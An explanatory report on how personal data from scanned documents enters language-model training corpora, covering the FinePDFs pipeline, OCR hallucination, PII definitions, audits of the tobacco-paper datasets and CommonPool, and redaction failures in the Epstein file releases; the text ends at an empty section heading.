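# Personal information in training corpora built from scanned documents: detection, removal and remaining risk

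## How scanned documents become training text, and what counts as personal information

A large language model learns to predict text from a training corpus, a very large collection of writing that mostly comes from the public web. For years that writing came from web pages, but since about 2025 several corpus builders have added hundreds of millions of PDF files. Some of these are scanned images of paper letters, forms, case files and résumés written for a few readers. The software that converts the images to text also copies the names, addresses and account numbers in them.

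### Why corpus builders turned to PDFs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has described in unusual detail how it built *FinePDFs* (2025), the largest public corpus made only of PDFs. The company had already built two corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web content, and by its own account had effectively used up the ordinary web pages there, leaving the PDFs. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the crawl, but they tend to be long. The median document in the finished corpus has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice the figure for comparable web corpora, and the longest 5% exceed 68,000. The corpus holds about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages.

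InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) covered the dataset's release that September. Hugging Face's article on how it built the dataset is dated 6 January 2025, which cannot be right because the article cites work from December 2025. The PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) lists the same article under 6 January 2026.

Hugging Face trained small test models on different corpora, and those trained on a mixture of PDFs and web pages outperformed those trained on the strongest web corpus in the comparison. Other developers have also turned to PDFs. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI ran its own crawl and collected 238 million PDFs, of which 160 million remained after filtering and text extraction. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports parsing tens of millions of PDFs because the open web is short of specialised text in fields such as medicine and law. Documents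 in those fields tend to be about particular people.

A crawled corpus contains only files that were publicly accessible. Digital Corpora's *SAFEDOCS (CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED)*, the page for an earlier PDF collection, notes that a significant number of PDFs are behind logins because they contain personal or confidential material. Publicly accessible files can still expose personal information, because the person who uploads a file is often not the person it is about.

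### What a PDF stores

A PDF describes how a page should look through commands that place letter shapes, draw lines and paint images in rectangles. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with its own title. The file has one entry for the "o", in a bold font at horizontal position 70.87 and height 709.48, another for the "l" at 86.49, and so on to the end of the word. These entries don't mark the letters as a word or the word as a title, and on a two-column page they don't record which column comes first. Extraction software has to infer all of this from positions and font sizes.

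Some PDFs include tags, metadata and annotations, which supply some structure. The PDF Association, the industry body for the format, complained that Hugging Face had ignored these, though it allowed that "nightmare", Hugging Face's word for the job, may be fair for scans. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) explains that each font has a table that maps its shapes to characters, and that this table may be missing, wrong or deliberately scrambled. The extracted text can then be gibberish even when the page looks perfect on screen.

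All this concerns born-digital PDFs, which are made on a computer and store their text as characters. A scanned PDF stores each page as an image with no characters, so software must recognise the text before anyone can use it. Many scans, however, also carry an invisible layer of text that recognition software added when the paper was digitised. An extraction program cannot tell this layer from born-digital text by its structure, however bad the recognition was. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* discarded 60% of the candidate material for its corpus because the text layer was malformed or came from poor recognition.

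Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of pages into text. Research on it began in the 1950s, commercial products followed in the late 1970s, and Tesseract, the first good open-source system, came out in 2006. Many systems chain several components, such as one that finds the blocks of a page and another that reads tables. Many recent systems are single vision-language models, which take the image of a page as input and write out its text token by token. They handle reading order and tables better than the alternatives, but they make different kinds of errors.

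### One letter's way into a corpus

Suppose that in March 1987 an insurer, Tarnwick Mutual, sent a two-page typed letter to Dorothy Pell of 14 Tanner Row, Ansterfield. In the letter, the insurer accepts her claim under policy TM-204471 for a hand injury at the Coldwell cannery on 9 January, and asks her to ring the claims clerk, Ron Haddow, on 555-0142. Thirty years later, a local history society scans a box of cannery papers and puts the letter on its website as a 2.3 MB PDF. (All names in the letter are invented.) FinePDFs' pipeline would treat the PDF roughly as follows.

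**Crawling.** Common Crawl's crawler finds the file and stores a copy, cutting off anything beyond a size limit, which rose from 1 MB to 5 MB in April 2025. Web pages seldom reach even 1 MB. In one crawl from 2023, the limit and other interruptions truncated about 2% of HTML pages and 25.6% of PDFs. Hugging Face therefore tried to download 303 million truncated files again from their original addresses. It retrieved 162 million, of which 137 million were PDFs. After adding the intact PDFs and removing exact copies and corrupted files, it had a pool of 1.29 billion. According to Digital Corpora, the SafeDocs project had earlier downloaded truncated files again for a single crawl and ended with nearly 8 million files.

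This step brought in many scans. In a sample that Hugging Face labelled by hand, 83 of 232 truncated files needed OCR, compared with 144 of 1,388 intact ones, as expected given that page images make files large. The scan of the Pell letter is 2.3 MB, so it enters the corpus only if the society still has it online when Hugging Face fetches it again. If the scan were 800 KB, Common Crawl would hold a complete copy, and deleting the file from the website would change nothing. The crawls go back to 2013, according to the card for Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, a subset of the corpus.

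Direct extraction reads the characters stored in a file and runs on ordinary processors. OCR with a vision-language model needs a graphics processor, and Hugging Face could not afford to run it on every file. It trained a classifier to choose between the two methods for each file, using XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs were measurements from eight randomly chosen pages and from the document as a whole. The training labels came from the hand-labelled sample of 1,620 files, 227 of which needed OCR.

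The classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 for files that need OCR, measured on the fifth of the sample held back for testing. F1 combines recall (the share of files needing OCR that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its picks that need OCR) in one number between 0 and 1. A random fifth would contain only about 45 files that need OCR, so the 0.71 is a rough estimate. Hugging Face then set the threshold to favour recall as far as its budget allowed, and sent 368.8 million files to OCR and 918.5 million to direct extraction.

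That means 29% of the files went to OCR. If the labelled sample was typical of the pool, only about 13% needed it, so many born-digital files probably went through a recognition model for no benefit. For the letter, the more serious mistake is to use direct extraction on a scan, which returns either nothing or whatever an old text layer contains. If the society's scanner software once read "Pell" as "Pe11", then "Pe11" enters the corpus.

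If the classifier labels the letter correctly, software renders each page as an image and a model called RolmOCR transcribes it. About 14% of files on this OCR route failed, compared with 1% on the direct route. Clean typescript should mostly come out correctly, but on a faint carbon copy a 4 may be transcribed as a 9, giving the letter another policyholder's number.

One clean-up script is meant to remove running headers and company names. It compares the lines at the top and bottom of each page, treats all digits as the same, and deletes patterns that recur on enough pages. If the insurer typed a header such as "Policy TM-204471, page 2" on each sheet, the script may well delete it, accidentally removing the policy number there but leaving it in the body of the letter.

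Hugging Face next checked each document's language and then filtered the English documents for spam. The filter is a small model trained on a larger model's ratings, which run from 0 to 5. The rating instructions give 1 point to forms and contact information, and 2 to business correspondence and letters. Hugging Face removed only documents that scored below 1, so Pell's letter would pass, as would most forms and address lists. The educational subset keeps only the top tenth of documents in each language, which would probably exclude a letter about an insurance claim.

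**Deduplication.** Exact duplicates go first: in English this took 582.7 million documents down to 363.7 million. After the spam filter a method called MinHash looks for near-duplicates. It computes short numerical fingerprints, or hashes, with a useful property: for any one hash, the probability that two documents agree equals their similarity *s*, the number of text fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Hugging Face grouped the hashes into 32 buckets of 10. Two documents count as a match if all ten hashes agree in at least one bucket, so

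P(match) = 1 − (1 − s¹⁰)³².

At a similarity of 0.8 this comes to about 97%, at 0.6 to about 18%, and at 0.5 to 3%. If the history society uploaded forty acceptance letters that differ only in the name and the policy number, most of them would probably be removed and one would stay, with one real person's details in it. Records with more individual content are more likely to remain. Hugging Face was surprised to find hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records from a single website in the finished corpus, and guessed that the changing names and detailed race descriptions had prevented matches. Case files that share a template but describe different events could remain for the same reason.

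**Privacy filtering.** The last step searches for email and IP addresses and replaces them. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained partly on FinePDFs, notes that other personal information may remain. A letter from 1987 contains neither kind of address, so it enters the corpus with Pell's name, street, policy number and injury still in it.

### When recognition invents text

A vision-language model generates text that is probable given the image and the words so far, so it can produce text even when the image contains little to transcribe. While looking through samples, people at Hugging Face noticed that RolmOCR produced fluent prose on blank or mostly graphical pages, always starting with "The". For one page containing only decorative handwriting, it produced three paragraphs on networks as a metaphor for modern society. This happened on about 0.1% of pages. Hugging Face selected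 the pages whose text began with "The", used another vision-language model to check whether each was blank or pictorial, and dropped the ones that were.

The 0.1% is therefore the rate of only one pattern, which was recognisable by its first word. An invented surname in the middle of a real but faded letter has no such marker. Hugging Face says that models of this type can make up names, tables and full pages in ways that are hard to detect, but it gives no rate for names.

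Poznanski and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a different model. When they prompted GPT-4o with only a page image, it tended to complete unfinished sentences, or to invent longer passages where the image was ambiguous. It invented text significantly less often when they added text blocks and their positions, extracted from the PDF file, to the prompt. A pure scan of an old paper document has no text to extract, so this safeguard is unavailable, though they report that their system still performs well on such files.

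Later models still have this problem. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which used the newer Dots.OCR to build a dataset from technical reports, says the model is also prone to hallucination and to losing its place in dense parts of a page. A check for text the model had missed found extraction problems on 291 of 7,525 pages. Invented text is harder to count because someone has to compare the output with the page.

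When the model invents text, it can protect one person's privacy and harm another's. If it turns "Mrs Pell" into "Mrs Pelham", the mistake hides Dorothy Pell but attributes her injury to anyone in Ansterfield actually named Pelham.

### What counts as personal information

European law has the broadest definition in common use. Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in *CHAPTER I* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. Someone is identifiable if others can pick them out directly or indirectly, for instance through a name, an identification number, location data, or factors specific to their physical, economic or social identity. A separate legal test covers how easy this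 has to be. The definition looks settled for now, since White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to defend it in negotiations over a reform of the GDPR.

This wording covers information *relating to* a person, so in a scanned document the sentence about the injured hand is personal data, and so is the name above it. The wording also makes no exception for information that is old, dull or already public.

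The usual American reference is the *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies. It defines PII to include anything that can distinguish or trace an individual's identity, such as a name, a social security number or a date and place of birth, and any other information that is "linked or linkable" to an individual, such as medical or employment information. Information is linked if it is already logically associated with other information about the person, and linkable if it could be, for example because the matching record is in a public register or turns up in a web search. The guide gives the example of a list of credit scores, which identifies nobody by itself but probably identifies everyone on it if age, address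 and gender are added.

NIST's examples also include handwriting, so Pell's signature on a claim form would count as personal information while the page is still an image, but a transcription keeps at most the name the signature spells.

The two definitions differ slightly. NIST's covers information that an agency maintains, and the guide says that some PII, such as a public staff phone directory, needs no confidentiality protection. Under both definitions, though, someone building a corpus has to look for more than names.

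It helps to divide identifying details further, because they identify people in different ways. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) sorts the identifiers on 500 pages of business documents into three groups, based on the GDPR, the NIST guide, US health-privacy law and Californian law.

- **Direct identifiers** name or reach a person by themselves: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers. The letter has "Dorothy Pell", "14 Tanner Row" and Haddow's telephone number.
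- **Linkage keys** lead to a person through some other record. They include policy, customer, employee, case and registration numbers. To a stranger TM-204471 is just a string of characters, but anyone with access to the insurer's files can turn it into Dorothy Pell.
- **Contextual identifiers** are details such as dates, places and organisations, which single someone out only in combination. Many people worked at the Coldwell cannery, and many people in Ansterfield had a bad 9 January 1987. Very few injured a hand at the cannery on that day.

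The mix of identifiers varies greatly with the type of document. On 113 pages from an archive of old industry papers, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues marked 1,143 direct identifiers, 109 linkage keys and 445 contextual identifiers. On 222 pages of advertising invoices and similar forms, contextual identifiers were far more common than direct ones, at 6,245 to 673. The researchers marked dates and places because of what they add to the other details on the page, without assuming that each one is personal data in isolation. The scheme has no label for the injury because it covers only details that a reader could use to find Pell, not what the reader would then learn about her.

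*Memorisation* means that a model has retained particular training text and someone can make the model reproduce it. If a model had memorised the Pell letter and a user typed in the opening words, the model might continue with her address and policy number.

*Re-identification* is working out who a person is from text after the obvious identifiers have been removed. If a filter deleted Pell's name, address and policy number, a reader could still identify her by looking up the cannery accident of 9 January 1987 in a local newspaper.

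## Personal information found in archives of scanned documents

Dorothy Pell's letter is invented, but real archives contain many pages like it. Researchers know IIT-CDIP best, a collection of papers that American tobacco companies had to release because of lawsuits. Several groups have built datasets from it to train and test document software. A team that searched five of those datasets by hand found 2,428 US Social Security numbers, the lifelong numbers that identify Americans to employers, banks and the tax authorities.

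### How personal information gets into scans

Personnel files include details such as birth dates and home addresses because the people who write them expect only a few readers, all with some reason to know this information. This becomes a problem when someone publishes the files decades later. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) explain that the tobacco papers contain personal data because litigation forced the companies to disclose internal records, such as personnel files and tax forms, and nobody removed the personal data first. The employees and job applicants in these records were not parties to the lawsuits.

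A law can require the same kind of release, like the one the US Congress passed in 2025 for the investigative files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Digitisation projects publish documents voluntarily, as the history society did when it put Pell's letter online.

Customs around personal information have also changed. American employers once routinely used Social Security numbers as staff numbers, so a clerk in 1975 would have typed one on a travel claim without hesitation. Employees handed over driver's licences and Social Security cards for ordinary administration, and photocopies ended up in the files.

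Forms concentrate personal information because people enter it box by box. They are also easy to misread. Larson and Leach reconstruct a citizenship field in which the printed option "U.S." comes right after the label, and the applicant's answer, "Sweden", comes later, after "Other". A program that takes the word nearest the label gets the wrong country, and a redaction program that does so deletes the printed option and leaves the applicant's answer.

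Signatures and handwritten notes add names that appear nowhere in the typed text. Stamps are a less obvious problem. Lawyers stamp an identification code on each page they disclose so that both sides can refer to it, and Larson and Leach found such codes on 92% of the pages they studied. In a public archive, the code might work as a linkage key, because a reader who has the text without the name could use the code to look for the name in the original scan.

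Attachments end up in scanned archives because people scan whole folders at once. A single PDF from an insurer might contain a routine cover sheet followed by the claimant's claim form, a doctor's report and a copy of her driving licence. A check of only the first page would miss the personal information in the rest of the file.

A file can also contain text that is not visible on the page. PDF metadata often includes the name or username of the file's creator. FinePDFs ignored metadata, which presumably kept many of those names out of the corpus. The invisible text layer that OCR software adds to a scan is more of a concern because extraction programs read it, including any words that someone later blacked out on the visible page.

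### The tobacco papers and the datasets made from them

IIT-CDIP contains about 7 million documents, or some 40 million pages, dating from roughly the 1950s to the early 2000s. Almost all are scans of paper, and almost all are in English. The collection, published in 2006, is a snapshot of a library of tobacco industry papers that the University of California, San Francisco, still runs.

The largest dataset made from IIT-CDIP is RVL-CDIP, which has 400,000 page images in 16 equal categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Since 2015 it has been the standard test of whether software can identify a page's document type. Tobacco3482 serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. Researchers use Tobacco800 to test whether software can find signatures, FUNSD to test whether it can extract information from forms, and DocVQA to test whether it can answer questions about a page. DocVQA draws on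 the wider San Francisco library, of which IIT-CDIP is a part.

While checking the dataset's category labels for *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) noticed how much personal information the résumés contained. In a sample of 1,000 résumés from the test set, 43.6% included a birth date, 19.9% a birthplace, 11.4% a mention of a spouse, children or marital status, 8.9% citizenship, and 7.7% a Social Security number. The researchers also saw Canadian national identity numbers and the names of spouses and children.

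The résumé category also includes executive biographies, business cards and the biographical sketches that US scientists attach to grant applications, so the percentages apply to all of these documents together. The three authors did not have the staff to check all 400,000 pages and left the other datasets for later.

### The hand inspection of 2024

*De-Identification of Sensitive Personal Data in Datasets Derived from IIT-CDIP* (Larson, Cornehl Lima and colleagues, 2024) reports an inspection of these datasets by nine people, including Stefan Larson, the expert annotator who organised it. They recorded eleven types of information that universities and the US government treat as sensitive, and drew a box around each instance on the page.

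Larson and his colleagues inspected every page of the four smaller datasets. In RVL-CDIP, which has many duplicates, they skipped repeated pages. They also spent less effort there on categories that were public from the start, such as advertisements and news articles, or that seldom concern people, such as product specifications. Two people inspected about half of RVL-CDIP, and Larson alone inspected the rest, as well as DocVQA and Tobacco800. The team decided against hiring crowdworkers, partly because of the cost and partly because it would have shown the data to many more strangers.

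| Type | RVL-CDIP | DocVQA | Tobacco3482 | Tobacco800 | FUNSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 400,000 | 12,767 | 3,482 | 1,290 | 199 | 417,738 |
| Social Security number | 2,342 | 70 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2,428 |
| Date of birth | 12,800 | 232 | 62 | 7 | – | 13,101 |
| Place of birth | 6,125 | 123 | 29 | 7 | – | 6,284 |
| Marital, parental or spousal status | 4,228 | 116 | 18 | 7 | – | 4,369 |
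| Home address | 3,908 | 276 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4,192 |
| Citizenship or nationality | 2,647 | 49 | 19 | – | – | 2,715 |
| Home telephone | 1,801 | 143 | 4 | – | – | 1,948 |
| Sex or gender | 602 | 88 | 3 | – | – | 693 |
| Age | 219 | 44 | – | – | – | 263 |
| Health status | 60 | 2 | – | – | – | 62 |
| Religious affiliation | 43 | 4 | – | – | – | 47 |
| Pages with at least one | 15,956 | 360 | 66 | 12 | 2 | 16,396 |

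(The 2024 paper prints 670 as the total for sex or gender, but its rows add up to 693, the figure that Larson and Leach now give.)

These counts fit the earlier sample well. RVL-CDIP has 25,000 résumés. If 7.7% of them contain a Social Security number and 43.6% contain a date of birth, as in the sample, that is roughly 1,900 résumés with a number and about 10,900 with a date. Most of the 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth are therefore probably in résumés.

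The totals count appearances, so the number of people affected is probably lower. The datasets overlap, and a number on one page is counted again in every dataset that includes the page. Duplicates within RVL-CDIP also cause repeat counts. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of its test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages.

The inspection undercounts personal information in another respect. The team left out names because letterheads, signature blocks and distribution lists are full of them. It also left out business addresses and phone numbers, reasoning that firms mostly publish these deliberately. Pell's letter would therefore count as affected because it has her home address, but her name and the clerk's telephone number would not be marked. The overall share of 3.9% covers only pages with something from the list of eleven. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues' counts on old industry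 papers suggest that including names would mark far more pages.

The annotators agreed closely about which pages contained sensitive data. On Tobacco3482 and FUNSD, five of them reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.918. This statistic is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate one would expect by chance. The correction matters here. Only 68 of the 3,681 pages in those two datasets contain anything sensitive, so people who answered "no" to everything would almost always agree. Kappa doesn't reveal what all the annotators overlooked, though, and it doesn't apply to the pages that only one person saw.

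### What the automatic detectors missed

Nine people had to read these pages because software cannot find the data reliably. The 2024 team tested Presidio, an open-source tool that relies largely on patterns, and commercial services from Google, Microsoft (Azure) and Amazon. The tools work on text, so the researchers first ran Amazon's text-recognition software on 1,773 pages that they knew contained personal information. They measured each tool's recall for each type of information, counting pages rather than individual details.

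| Tool | Age | Sex or gender | Date of birth | Social Security number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 1.00 | – | – | 0.97 |
| Google | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Amazon | 1.00 | – | – | 0.77 |
| Azure | 1.00 | – | – | 0.70 |

None of the four tools had a detector for the other seven types. Several detect addresses and phone numbers in general, but they can't distinguish home from office ones, so they would flag every letterhead in the archive.

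The misses on Social Security numbers are more surprising, since these numbers have a fixed format of nine digits. But many other numbers have the same format, so a detector may look for a nearby keyword such as "SSN" to avoid false alarms. On a form with columns, the heading "Social Security #" can be well above the number, too far away in the extracted text for the tool to connect them. On a biographical sketch, the number may follow the name in brackets, with no label. A test on ordinary sentences would not reveal the errors that these layouts cause.

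If 1,000 scanned pages each contained a Social Security number, a tool with recall of 0.97 would miss about 30 of them, and one with recall of 0.70 would miss about 300. The test can't show how many false alarms the tools would raise, because every page in it contained personal information. The tools tested were also 2024 versions. Larson and Leach cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who tried several language models on data that included RVL-CDIP and found that they did worse on Social Security numbers than a pattern-based baseline.

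### Replacing real details with invented ones

The usual way to hide a detail on a page image is to cover it with a black or white box. Larson and colleagues proposed replacing it with a synthetic value of the same type. Their pipeline erases the marked region and writes the new value in the gap. It takes values such as nationalities and religions from lists, and generates phone numbers, Social Security numbers and addresses with a program called Faker. It then adds blotches and faint lines to the new text so it looks as worn as the rest of the scan.

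Larson and Leach have since refined the method. Their version picks the best match among 19 typefaces, measures the size and slant of the surrounding words, fills the gap with nearby paper texture, and redraws any ruled lines. It gives a repeated value the same replacement throughout a page and chooses postcodes that fit the state.

If a claim form gives Dorothy Pell's date of birth as 4/12/41 and her status as MARRIED, the pipeline might replace these with 9/14/52 and WIDOWED. Her name would normally stay, because the annotators did not mark names. The replacement protects her real birth date, but the page now contains two false statements about a named person, and a language model trained on the page could learn them. The pipeline was intended for other uses, such as classifying pages and answering questions about them, where only the type of the value matters.

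Those uses are also the main reason to replace personal information with invented values rather than cover it with a box. The question "When was the applicant born?" becomes unanswerable if a box covers the birth date, but stays usable if the date is replaced with an invented one. Replacement also makes any real number that the annotators missed harder to pick out from the invented ones.

The experiments support replacement less strongly than these arguments do. The team prepared four versions of each of 445 résumés: the original, one with black boxes, one with white boxes and one with synthetic text. A classifier gave every résumé the same label in all four versions. Its confidence changed on average by 0.0036 with black boxes, 0.0022 with white boxes and 0.0024 with synthetic text, so white boxes did at least as well as synthetic text. On a measure of image similarity, the synthetic version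 was closer to the original than the white-box version was for 61.6% of the résumés and less close for 28.3%. A résumé with a few small patches changed still looks like a résumé, and in most affected pages the patches cover less than 2% of the area. The experiments did not test whether the changed pages are equally useful for training a language model.

The method also reveals some features of the original text. A five-digit date written with slashes becomes another date in the same format, and an address keeps its number of lines. The pipeline leaves 3.8% of the marked regions blank, including signatures and statements about health, because they follow no standard format. Larson and Leach say the method provides no formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

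### What happened to the datasets

The 2024 team told Hugging Face about the problem, and the company disabled the preview that let visitors view RVL-CDIP's pages in a browser, but the files stayed up. In August 2026 Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RVL-CDIP* showed 1,222 downloads for the preceding month, compared with 1,765 when Larson, Lim and Leach checked in February 2023. Under the heading "Personal and Sensitive Information", the card had only the template's placeholder for more information.

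Larson and Leach have released de-identified versions of all five datasets, along with the replacement software. They withhold the positions of the sensitive details because a list of positions would guide anyone with a copy of the originals straight to the Social Security numbers. The originals remain available for download, and they admit that even describing the problem could help a malicious reader. They judge that the benefit of removing the numbers from datasets in active use outweighs this risk, but hold this view "with less confidence than we would like".

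The clean versions also come too late for models already trained on the old ones. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, and in 22 of them the model was pretrained on IIT-CDIP or a dataset derived from it. Most of these models process documents and few resemble a chatbot, but text from the archive is also in circulation. In November 2024, Hugging Face's *IIT-CDIP* page offered a version of the parent collection as text and tables, with between 1 and 10 million rows. Nobody has checked the parent collection the way the 2024 team checked the datasets derived from it, and RVL-CDIP covers only about 1% of its pages.

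### When redaction fails

Much of this data would be missing if the tobacco companies had redacted their papers before release. But redaction can fail if the reviewer overlooks a detail or covers it without deleting it.

The second failure can happen because a PDF stores letters and shapes separately, so drawing a black rectangle over a name hides it on screen and in print but leaves it in the file. The same can happen with a scan if someone blacks out the image but leaves the invisible text layer unchanged.

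Whether a covered name enters the corpus depends on how the text is extracted. Direct extraction reads the stored characters, including any under a rectangle, so a supposedly deleted name can enter the corpus as ordinary text even if no one tries to uncover it. OCR reads only what is visible on the page, so it misses the covered name, although a vision-language model may invent text to fill the gap. FinePDFs' pipeline used direct extraction for most of its files. Corpus builders could prevent such leaks by checking whether shapes cover any of the text, or by removing old text layers and running OCR again.

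Both failures occurred in the release of the Epstein files. Epstein died in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. On 19 November 2025, President Trump signed the law requiring the files' publication. A month later, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote to Congress that the Justice Department was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages while protecting victims (Blanche, 2025). Within days, The Washington Times (2025) reported that blacked-out passages in papers from a civil case against the executors of Epstein's estate were still readable, and that people were sharing the text on social media.

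A much larger batch followed on 30 January 2026, bringing the total to more than 3.5 million pages. The main problem in this batch was names and numbers that reviewers had not covered at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The latest Epstein files are rife with uncensored photos and victims' names* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and other news organisations found victims' names, bank account numbers and Social Security numbers in full view. NPR's review, reported in OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026), found the names of victims who had never been publicly identified.

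Lawyers told a New York judge that the errors had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". PBS News' *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files that may* (2026) reported that the department then withdrew several thousand documents and media files. In November 2026, Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named in Epstein* (2026) described an FBI document acknowledging that the release had also named some of the bureau's personnel by mistake. That month, a Republican-led House committee criticised the administration for botching the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

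The journalists were looking for failures in an enormous release, so their findings can't be used to estimate an error rate. But serious mistakes happened despite legal duties and intense public attention, and an ordinary archive usually has fewer reviewers and less reason to worry about mistakes. Duplicates probably make review harder, because a reviewer has to catch the same name three times if a letter appears in three folders.

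Withdrawing a document after publication helps only in part, because anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, convert it to text and pass it on, as people have done with the tobacco papers. A web crawler that visited before the withdrawal would also have a copy.

### How far the tobacco figures carry

A person reading a page can confirm that it contains a Social Security number and can usually tell whose it is. People can also recognise types of information that no detector exists for, which is how the 2024 team found health statements and photographs on driver's licences. But reading is slow. A separate review of RVL-CDIP's category labels took seven annotators about two years, and FinePDFs has more than a thousand times as many documents as RVL-CDIP.

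The 4% of affected pages in RVL-CDIP can't be assumed to hold for other scans, because the figure depends heavily on choices the dataset's builders made for reasons unrelated to privacy. They gave all 16 categories the same number of pages, so résumés make up a sixteenth of the dataset regardless of how common they were in the archive. They also took mostly first pages, which leaves out most attachments. In addition, the documents come from one American industry, in decades when Social Security numbers appeared on many kinds of staff paperwork.

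The mix of document types alone can change how common birth dates are. If about 10,900 of the 12,800 birth dates are in résumés, the remaining 375,000 pages have about 1,900, or one per 200 pages. At the same rates, birth dates would appear on about 0.9% of pages in a collection where 1% of the pages are résumés, and on about 13% in a personnel archive with 30% résumés. Finding the rate in a corpus taken from the web requires reading a sample of that corpus.

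## Sample audits of web-scale training sets

CommonPool, a public training set released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion captioned images. A person viewing one image per second would need about 400 years to see them all. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited a thousandth of the set and used the results to estimate what the rest contains.

### How to audit a set too large to read

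Auditors can choose which documents to read by drawing a random sample. Every document has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled documents that contain birth dates or home addresses estimates the share in the whole set. This works well for common types of personal information. But if one document in 100,000 contains a passport number, a random sample of 2,000 will almost certainly contain none.

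Auditors can also search with keywords or a detection tool. A search finds rare items much faster, but only the ones it can recognise, so the count is a minimum. Auditors often combine the two methods by drawing a random sample that is still far too large to read, searching it, and checking the hits by hand. The hand check removes false alarms but can't recover items the search missed. They then scale the confirmed count up to the full set and give a margin of error for the random sampling.

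### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

CommonPool is a dataset for training models that connect images with text. Its curators took the links from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and distribute only a table of image addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images from the original websites. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest official version, 12.8 million randomly chosen samples. By then 21.4% of the links no longer worked. The researchers ran OCR on the images, searched the captions and recognised text with keywords and Presidio, and looked at the hits.

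An audit of a sample from CommonPool, a web-scale training set, found credit cards with full names and security codes, American driver's licences and Social Security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates. The auditors did not estimate how many the full set contains. They traced one Social Security number, in a military document, to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had taken its copy from a different image-hosting site, so the owner could have deleted the original without affecting the copy.

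They did make an estimate for résumés. They searched the recognised text for words such as "resume", "cv" and "cover letter", which returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 downloaded. After they removed images that were illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé or cover letter, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 of the 805, counting a match only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

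Most of the 168 gave contact details, and 112 included a physical address. Many also had a photograph or a date and place of birth, and some had a passport or driver's licence number. Some mentioned religion, race, disability or a criminal record. The applicants also disclosed other people's information, including referees' contact details, a father's name and children's dates of birth.

### From 168 résumés to 136,000

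The published estimate of at least 136,000 résumé images can be rebuilt from the paper's figures.

1. The sample is 12.8 million out of 12.8 billion, or one in 1,000. The best single estimate for the full set is therefore 168 × 1,000 = 168,000.
2. Another random sample of the same size would have given a slightly different count. For rare items, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, here √168 ≈ 12.96.
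3. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. That is 168 ± 25.4, or about 142.6 to 193.4. Hong and colleagues gave 142,000 to 194,000 in the first version of their paper.
4. The paper has three such intervals, and if each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one of them misses could be as high as 15%. The revised version therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the intervals. With three intervals, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.394.
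5. The result is 168 ± 31.03, or 136.97 to 199.03. Multiplied by 1,000 and rounded outwards, this gives the published range of 136,000 to 200,000.

The margin covers only sampling error, not the résumés that the search missed, of which there were probably many. In a test on 100 images from the set, the OCR program found 68% of the legible words, and the search keywords were in English. A separate search of the captions found about 14,000 more candidates, too many to check by hand. The last step also excluded people with private profiles or no profile. Scaling up the 805 résumés that were not obviously fake gives a total of about 805,000, though some of those may describe invented people.

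The estimate also counts images, so duplicates probably make it higher than the number of people. Hong and colleagues note that 20 of the 168 résumés had duplicates across image-hosting sites, but a sample of one in 1,000 gives a poor estimate of how many copies of each résumé the full set contains.

### Why captions are not enough

The captions in CommonPool are alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images for people who can't see them. If the history society had posted Dorothy Pell's letter as an image, the caption might have been "Cannery letter, 1987". A filter that checks only captions would find no personal information, although the letter contains a lot of it.

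In the sample, Presidio flagged 1.3 million names in captions and 3.3 million in the text recognised from images. It flagged 370,000 addresses in captions and 1.4 million in image text. Many of these hits were false alarms, so the ratios are only rough. Presidio flagged more email addresses in captions (16,000) than in image text (3,000), perhaps because a single misread character can stop an email address from matching.

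CommonPool's curators did not filter names or numbers out of the captions or images. Their main privacy measure was blurring faces, which leaves names in captions and personal details on pages of text.

FinePDFs does not have this problem because its privacy filter runs after OCR, but a dataset builder who chose files by title or web address would face it.

### The faces that blurring missed

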